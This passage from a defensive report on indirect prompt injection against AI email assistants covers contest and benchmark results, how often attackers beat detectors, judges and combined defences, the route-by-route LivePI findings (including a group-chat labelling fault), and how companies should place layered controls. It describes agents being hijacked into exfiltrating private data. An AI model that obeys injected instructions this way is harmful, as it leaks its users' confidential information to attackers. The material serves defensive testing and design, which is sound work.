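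The overall rate of 0.8% has similar problems. Participants sometimes sent harmless messages to learn how a detector behaved, and they often submitted the same text several times, so the 370,724 attempts contained only 169,598 different messages. The high retrieval rate is also misleading, because the first two levels always included the attacker's email.

### Teams that beat each defence

A team that failed 500 times before succeeding once has a success rate of 0.2%, but it has still stolen the data. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of the teams that tried a given setting eventually succeeded. The results for level 4 with GPT-4o-mini were as follows.

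| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Model as judge | 31.8% |
| All four together | 16.6% |

Multiplying the rates at which teams beat each of the four defences alone gives 4.4%, but 16.6% of teams beat the combination. Multiplication gives too low a result here because it assumes that beating one defence doesn't make a team more likely to beat another. A skilled team is likely to do well against all of them, and several leading teams reported that emails that got past the judge usually got past Prompt Shield and TaskTracker too. The overlap wasn't complete, since the combined rate would have been 31.8% if every team that beat the judge had also beaten the other three defences.

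The comparison is not exact, because different teams tried different settings. If mostly strong teams attacked the combination, their success rate would be higher than a typical team's. Even so, the combination stopped more teams than the best single defence, so adding defences helped.

How effective the judge appears depends heavily on the measure. The researchers later tested each detector on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, and the judge caught 99.4% of them. Yet almost a third of the teams that faced the judge at level 4 found an email that got past it. Most of the attacks in the later test had probably been written for other settings, while a team facing the judge could keep revising its email until it worked.

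The judge did make attackers work harder. Across all levels, teams that succeeded made an average of 506 failed attempts against the judge before their first success, compared with 159 against TaskTracker and 89 against Prompt Shield. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded. The number of attempts also varied widely between teams, with a standard deviation of 948 for the judge, so 506 is not typical.

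### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the contest's overall success rate of 0.81%, an attacker has an 8% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 56% within 100 and 98% within 500. An attacker who uses a program to write the emails could make 500 attempts in an afternoon.

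Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. But if the same obstacle blocks every attempt, repeating the attack may achieve nothing. That would explain why, in the results The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better over 100 attempts than the formula predicts.

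Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show the second effect. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attempts to make an agent running an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, it would have risen to almost 100%. The attacks worked far better for some tasks than for others, so the average rate was not enough to predict the result of repeating them.

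*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which attackers could revise their text. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants as a group did not become much more efficient. Individual participants may have, because they could move to a new model or scenario whenever they liked.

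The formula also assumes that the defender does nothing between attempts. If Dana's company received 100 malicious emails from one source and its classifier flagged half of them, the security team would have 50 warnings without having to judge the other emails. It could then block the sender or suspend the assistant's email tool. This works only if someone reads the warnings and the attacker cannot easily change addresses.

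### The second phase

Microsoft strengthened the defences and reopened the contest for five weeks in March 2025. Participants made 90,916 attempts, and none succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place.

However, Abdelnabi and colleagues cannot say which improvement was responsible, because they made several at once. They updated Prompt Shield, ran TaskTracker on newer models and rewrote the judge's instructions. They also added warnings to the system prompt, removed special markers from incoming text and blocked close copies of successful attacks from the first phase.

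The second phase also used only the first two levels, so nobody had to steal a figure from another email. Level 1 had been the hardest for attackers of GPT-4o-mini in the first phase, even though it had the shortest context window. The lack of successful attacks therefore does not show that the improved defences would have stopped the 16.6% of teams that had beaten level 4.

The attacks seem to have become harder to detect. The first-phase version of Prompt Shield caught 60.4% of the attacks that triggered the tool in the first phase, but only 42.5% of those in the second. Comparing success rates between the phases would not show this, because both the attacks and the defences had changed.

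### Old attacks on newer models

The researchers also ran the collected attacks on models that had not been in the contest. In these tests, they counted an attack as successful if it caused an unauthorised call to the email tool, a weaker requirement than passing every stage.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | 32.0% |
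| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 22.8% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates do not describe current models. The rates are still useful for judging benchmarks from the same period. In earlier agent benchmarks, GPT-5 had failed on at most 0.2% of the attacks and SecAlign on less than 5%. The contest emails succeeded far more often against both models, even though nobody had adapted the emails to either one.

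The researchers also had a language model rewrite the attacks for a new purpose, and 28% of the rewritten attacks made GPT-4o upload a file to an outside server. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks from a summary of techniques that had worked in the contest. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. The researchers did not try to improve the attacks that failed, so these figures are not an estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

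### Why fixed benchmarks become too easy

A fixed benchmark uses the same attacks every time, so it is easy to repeat and good for detecting whether an update has made an assistant worse. However, developers can train models and filters on published attacks, and the benchmark then measures resistance to methods that real attackers may have abandoned.

When CAISI tested the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, the strongest existing attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks, and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack parts of the benchmark, although the testers had not designed them for those.

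A large number of test cases can make a benchmark look more varied than it is. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that the indirect injection benchmark BIPIA builds about 35,000 cases from 50 attack templates, and that the web agent benchmark WASP builds 84 cases from two. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that a larger collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A company should therefore ask a tester how many different methods a test used, as well as how many attacks.

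Contests produce new attacks, but their results depend on who takes part and what counts as success. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the researchers treat the success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents were to a single message. But in nearly all scenarios, an attack that stole data would have counted as a failure if the agent's final reply showed any sign of it, so the rates could also be too low for a company that cares about any theft.

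CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. A company that reuses old attacks in its tests would learn more from those that succeeded against a strong model.

### LivePI and the routes into an agent

Many benchmarks also simulate the email system and other tools, so they can miss faults in the software that connects a model to real tools. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, May 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own machines, using real email, chat and other accounts set up for the purpose. Its 169 cases cover five malicious goals, including sending out private files and a summary of the user's inbox. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded by each route. "Web tutorial" means a public page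 that the agent fetched as reference material.

| Route | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
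| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group chat results came at least partly from the software around the models. OpenClaw gave messages from any member of a group the same label as requests from its user, but labelled tool results differently. A stranger in the chat could therefore give the agent instructions that looked like the user's own. Choosing a more resistant model did not help, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the fault.

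The overall rates depend heavily on how many cases each route has. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. If each of the five routes in the table counted equally, the overall attack success rate against that model would be 30.4% instead of 10.7%. For a company whose agent reads email but has no access to group chat, the 2% rate for email is more relevant than the overall rate. The four repository cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they show a serious weakness.

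Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a monitor that checked each tool call. With both in place, no attack on the GPT-5.3-Codex agent achieved its goal. But they had written seven of the monitor's rules for the kinds of resources that the benchmark's attacks target, and they tested the defence with only one model, without repeating the runs. The monitor also referred some suspicious calls to a person instead of blocking them, so part of the protection depends on that person refusing them.

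### What a sound test records

Suppose Dana's company hires testers to steal the discount from a copy of her assistant. If they report only that 1% of their attacks succeeded, the company won't know which control to improve or how long a determined attacker would need, so the testers should record several other results too.

For every attempt, the log should show whether the text entered the context window, whether a detector flagged it, which tool calls the model proposed, which of them ran, and what data left. The testers should also let the model process flagged emails in an isolated copy of the system, as the contest did. Otherwise the company cannot tell whether the detector is catching attacks that would have worked or only ones the model would have ignored.

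A failed attack is evidence of a model's resistance only if the model read it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed injections in the results of successive tool calls by a GPT-4o-mini agent. Attacks in the first result succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, and attacks in the second succeeded in only 4 of 20. But in 13 of those later trials, the agent finished its work before reaching the attack. The attack succeeded in four of the seven trials where the agent did reach it. These numbers are small, but they show how an agent can seem resistant because its task was short. Anthropic avoids this problem in its browser tests by counting only attacks that the model encountered.

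Testers should report the success rate per attempt, the share of goals they eventually achieved, how many attempts each goal took, and when they stopped. In the April 2026 evaluation by Deep and colleagues, some defences lasted more than 200 rounds before failing, so they would have passed a shorter test.

A report of zero successful attacks should also give the number of attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in browser tests of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model would face, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. Attackers do not choose attacks at random, so their success rate could be higher.

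The report should state whether the testers knew which defences were in use, could read the assistant's replies and could see a detector's verdict. A stranger writing to Dana would know less than the contest participants did. A former employee might know more, including the name of the file that holds the price plan. Testing both cases would show how much the company's safety depends on keeping such details secret.

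Abdelnabi and colleagues measured false alarms by running their detectors on 1,000 real emails from Enron. Prompt Shield flagged none, the judge flagged 5.0%, and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. Together, the detectors flagged 10% of the emails. At that rate, Dana's company, which receives 5,000 genuine emails a day, would get 500 false alarms a day. The judge had raised none on the short emails written for the contest, so a company should measure false alarms on its own mail.

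To measure how much usefulness the controls take away, the testers should give the assistant ordinary tasks with the controls on and off, and count how many it completes correctly each way. Zhao and colleagues report that their defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work, but those calls belonged to 123 tasks, so the interruptions could have affected up to 7% of the tasks.

Without this measurement, a control can look effective because it has broken the assistant. Phi-3 resisted almost every attack when spotlighting was on and the context window was long, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not process the marked text properly. An assistant that cannot read its email will not follow an attacker's instructions or answer Dana's customers.

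## Choosing where to put the defences

Dana's company cannot afford every control described so far, and some would interfere with each other. It has to decide where the next control would do the most good, which depends on what each control costs and how many attacks it stops.

### What each defence costs

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 21 classes of defence and sorted them into three types. Prevention blocks a threat, mitigation makes an attack less likely to succeed, and remediation limits the harm after a compromise. They also rated each class by how much it disrupts users and how much work it takes to build and maintain. The table shows 14 of the classes.

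| Stage | Defence | Type | Disruption to users | Effort to build | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injection filters | Mitigation | Low | Low | High |
| | Plan-then-execute | Mitigation | Medium | Medium | Low |
| | Separate processing of instructions and data | Prevention | High | High | Medium |
| Privilege escalation | Model training | Mitigation | Low | High | Low to high |
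| | Text marking and reminders | Mitigation | Low | Low | Low |
| | Agreement among several agents | Mitigation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Lateral movement | Least privilege for tools | Mitigation | Medium | High | Medium |
| | Isolation of sensitive data from the model | Mitigation | Low | Medium | High |
| Actions on objective | Checking actions against authorised aims | Mitigation | Low | Medium | Low |
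| | Fixed policies on tools and conversations | Prevention or mitigation | Low to high | Medium | Medium |
| | Running actions in a sandbox | Prevention | High | High | Low |
| | Canary tokens | Remediation | Low | Low | Low |
| | Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Mitigation | Low | High | Medium |
| | Passing on only the data a task needs | Mitigation | Medium | High | Medium |

Brodt and colleagues describe three defences under initial access and five under privilege escalation. They count three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. They also call the actions on objective stage neglected, although they count seven defences there. The gaps at reconnaissance and command and control matter less for data theft, because a thief can skip both stages.

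They conclude that every preventive measure significantly reduces usability. This conclusion is based on only three classes of defence, two that always prevent an attack and one that does so if its policy is strict enough. They also define high disruption as placing hard limits on what a system can do, so a defence that blocks something outright was likely to be rated highly disruptive. How much a defence actually reduces usability depends on the assistant's job. If an assistant only writes to colleagues, a rule against writing to anyone else doesn't restrict its users.

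The ratings do not measure how many attacks a defence stops. Text marking has a low burden on all three measures, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past it more than 95% of the time. The survey also has no separate class for checking where data is going, although sandboxing and fixed policies can include such a check. A company should therefore use the ratings to compare the burdens of controls that other evidence shows to be effective.

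### Defending every stage

Brodt and colleagues expect injections to get in, so in their plain-language account they recommend that defenders limit privilege escalation and reconnaissance, prevent persistence, disrupt command and control, and restrict what an agent may do. They argue that an application open to injection is at lower risk if it has no lasting memory, cannot reach other systems and cannot take high-impact actions.

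Microsoft described its own version of this approach in July 2025. It has three layers:

- **Preventing the injection.** Developers use spotlighting and write system prompts that discourage the model from following outside instructions.
- **Detecting it.** Alerts from the Prompt Shields classifier can go to the same system that security staff use for other threats. Staff can then connect an injected email with other signs of an attack.
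- **Limiting the impact.** Customers can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft also blocks known ways of sending data out, such as images and certain untrusted links.

Where Microsoft cannot block or detect the harm well enough, it asks for the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft compares the third layer to protections in ordinary software that keep a memory error from turning into a break-in. It prefers deterministic controls because they give firm guarantees, but says nobody has yet found a deterministic way to detect indirect injection. The first two layers therefore reduce the number of attacks, and the third has to deal with those that succeed.

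### Removing one condition

Willison is much less interested in reducing the number of attacks. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of them, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. He advises people who combine tools themselves never to let his three conditions for theft occur together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

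- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developers must have another reliable way to check them. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

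Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like Dana's. Its developers could let it read only mail from trusted senders, or keep it away from sensitive data. They could also let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. In other cases, the assistant's job largely determines which property to restrict.

| Assistant | Property restricted | How |
|---|---|---|
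| Travel booking | Acting and communicating | The user confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only addresses returned by trusted sources |
| Web research | Private data | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved sessions |
| Internal programming | Untrustworthy input | Software filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it |

These restrictions vary in strength. A list of permitted recipients is a fixed rule. A person checking drafts can make mistakes, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking. Admitting only mail from trusted senders also leaves a gap, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message. Meta's rule reduces the severity of the risk deterministically, as Meta says it does, only when software enforces the restriction and the restriction has no such gap.

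Willison also objected, in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025), that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change things as "safe". An injected instruction can make an agent do damage even if the agent has no access to private data. This objection matters less for data theft, since such an agent has nothing private to send.

### How each approach would spend the same budget

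The two approaches overlap more than their advocates' emphasis suggests. None of these sources relies on a filter to catch every injection, and all of them recommend limits on what a hijacked model can do. Microsoft blocks outgoing channels, as Willison would advise, and Meta calls defence in depth critical. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) combines the two approaches by advising companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For instance, a payment system should enforce the spending limit, and network controls should stop sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations. Another model can review actions and advise on them, but it should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

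The two approaches lead to different choices when resources are limited. Suppose Dana's company can spare one engineer for three months. Under Microsoft's approach, the engineer would do some work on each layer, such as marking outside text, sending the filter's alerts to the security team, labelling confidential files and adding a confirmation step. Under the Rule of Two, the engineer might spend nearly all the time preventing the assistant from sending anything to a stranger, including through links and images, and then testing that restriction.

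The layered plan gives some protection against injections that do not steal data, such as those that falsify a summary, and it produces warnings. The restriction on sending gives stronger protection against theft, but a single oversight can undo it, as the lapsed domain did in ForcedLeak. A company mainly worried about theft would do better to build the restriction first and then add a filter, partly for its warnings.

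Some experimental evidence supports combining different kinds of control. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences alone and in combinations of up to four on the AgentDojo benchmark. Without any defence, 13.3% of the attacks succeeded. The average fell to 7.1% with pairs of defences that both worked on text, and to 1.7% with pairs that combined a text defence with one that controlled tools. Both kinds of pair reduced useful work by a similar amount. The tests used fixed attacks on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the difference between the pairs is more informative than the rates.

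### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Dana's assistant reads her mail, searches the shared files and sends replies. A filter misses 40% of malicious emails, and the model follows the instructions in 10% of those. Nothing restricts where replies can go, so data leaks every time the model follows those instructions. The chance that one malicious email succeeds is 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%.

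The company is considering two improvements. One is to buy a second filter that also misses 40% of malicious emails when used alone. The other is to let the assistant send replies automatically only to colleagues and existing customers, and save all other replies as drafts. The company estimates that this destination check would still let 2% of leaks through, for example when an attacker has got onto the customer list.

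| Arrangement | Calculation | Success per email | Chance of a leak in 200 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 0.40 × 0.10 | 4% | 99.97% |
| Two filters that fail independently | 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.10 | 1.6% | 96% |
| Two filters, where the second misses 90% of what the first missed | 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.10 | 3.6% | 99.9% |
| One filter and a destination check | 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.02 | 0.08% | 15% |

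Even if the two filters fail independently, an attacker who sends 200 emails will almost certainly succeed. To match the destination check by filtering alone, the company would need filters that together miss only 0.8% of malicious emails. Filters that strict would probably also block many more genuine emails.

How much a second filter helps depends on how often both filters miss the same email. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the formula for two defences that examine the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares they miss alone and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

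p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When ρ is 0, the misses are independent, and multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of emails that both filters miss. For two filters that each miss 40%, the formula becomes 0.16 + 0.24ρ. In the third row of the table, both filters miss the same 36% of emails, so ρ is about 0.83. The formula may not hold when the defences run in sequence, because the first can change the text that the second receives.

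That correlation is higher than those Yang (2026) measured between similar controls in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Yang gave 1,119 labelled agent actions to four language models acting as judges and to a set of fixed rules. The median correlation was 0.43 between two judges and 0.014 between the rules and a judge, so the rules' misses were almost independent of the judges'. Yang tested checks on actions, not on incoming mail, and no attacker adapted to them. Even if Dana's two filters had a correlation of 0.43, about 26% of malicious emails would get past both. The success rate per email would be 2.6%, and the chance of a leak in 200 attempts would still be above 99%.

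The 15% for the destination check also needs careful interpretation, because a fixed rule does not fail at random. If the customer list contains an address the attacker controls, the check will let data through to that address every time. Suppose the 2% is the chance that such a gap exists and the attacker knows about it. The chance of a leak in 200 attempts is then also about 2%, because the attacker almost always succeeds with such a gap and never succeeds without one. The company can reduce this risk by searching for gaps, but it can't remove a filter's errors by inspecting the filter.

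With the destination check, Dana has to send replies to new enquirers herself, which takes time and brings back the risk that she will approve a bad one. If most of her routine questions come from strangers, the company might prefer to withhold the price plan and let the assistant answer them automatically.

### When the choice changes

An assistant that must browse the open web cannot work from a short list of permitted sites, so the company has to restrict its access to private data instead, as in Meta's example of the research assistant. If the task needs both the web and internal files, Meta suggests letting the assistant browse first. The software then turns off external communication for the rest of the session before the assistant opens any internal system.

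The order matters because text from a malicious page stays in the context window after the browsing ends. If the software turned communication back on later in the session, that text could make the model send out what it had read in the files. The block also has to cover links and images in the agent's replies.

**Highly sensitive data** lowers the acceptable level of risk. Dana's company might accept a 15% chance of revealing one discount, but a hospital could not accept the same chance of revealing patient records. OpenAI points out that when approval is required only before sending, the agent has already read the sensitive record, and the data may still leave by another permitted route. It advises companies to limit both what the agent can read and what it can send.

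The safest design keeps the most sensitive files away from any assistant that reads outside mail. A separate assistant with no outgoing channel can work on them. The company also has to look for copies, because removing the price plan from the shared files achieves little if Dana's older emails quote it.

A small team should give more weight to how much upkeep each defence needs. If it uses a filter, it should choose one that the vendor maintains, so that it can concentrate on a simple restriction, such as letting the assistant write drafts but not send them.

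*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) offers advice for teams that can deploy only some of its three layers. The first layer screens what the user types. The second scans retrieved documents and labels text by its source, and the third checks the model's reply. Together they reduced the average attack success rate across three models from 71.4% to 11.3%.

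| Layers kept | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| User input and retrieved text | 31.5% |
| User input and reply | 26.7% |
| Retrieved text and reply | 22.4% |
| All three | 11.3% |

Ahmed and colleagues recommend keeping the layers for retrieved text and replies, which is sensible for an assistant whose main threat is other people's mail. Their exact figures deserve less trust, because the attacks did not adapt to the defences and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. They also report that screening user input alone blocked 5.1% of harmless questions, while all three layers together blocked 4.8%. Adding layers should not make the first one block fewer questions. Their explanation is that the second layer stops injections before the third, but this does not account for the drop, because harmless questions contain no injections.

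### Common mistakes

Companies often add a filter that resembles one they already have because it scores well on its own. In Yang's study, adding rules for cloud systems reduced the share of dangerous actions missed by the rule set from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the extra rules caught nothing new when the original rules were already combined with any three of the judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but still caught some that groups of three judges had missed. Before buying a filter, Dana's company should therefore test it on attacks that got past its existing controls.

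Adding controls can also stop the assistant from doing its ordinary work. One of the four-defence combinations that Chen and colleagues tested stopped every fixed attack, but the agent using it completed only 5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80% without defences. They traced 30 of the agent's 38 failures to interactions between the defences. In a related test, text marking changed a file's number, so the agent could not find the file. When they made sure that one defence kept the information the next one needed, the completion rate rose from 5% to 35%.

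The four defences together gave no better protection than a much simpler pair when Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each combination. In both cases, 8% of the attacks succeeded. With the simpler pair, the system had completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks.

Another mistake is to defend only the point where injections enter. Deep and colleagues found that combining their defences without the output filter made leaks less serious but did not prevent them. The worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with at least 0.9 when each of those defences was used alone. A company that has put all its effort into incoming mail should test what happens after an injection succeeds. Testers can give a copy of the assistant a harmless instruction to send a made-up secret outside the company and check whether anything stops it.

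Approval steps fail when nobody reads the requests. In the worked example with one filter, suppose Dana had to approve every reply. If she rejected 90% of the leaking drafts, the success rate per email would fall from 4% to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one leak in 200 attempts would fall to 55%. If she was busy and rejected only 20%, that chance would be back above 99%, and she would still have to approve every harmless reply.

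OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, because the name of a familiar service is not enough. Dana would need to see that the recipient is a stranger and that the reply draws on the price plan. OpenAI also warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. If Dana tires of the approval requests and starts pasting customers' emails into an assistant the company doesn't manage, none of the company's controls will apply there.
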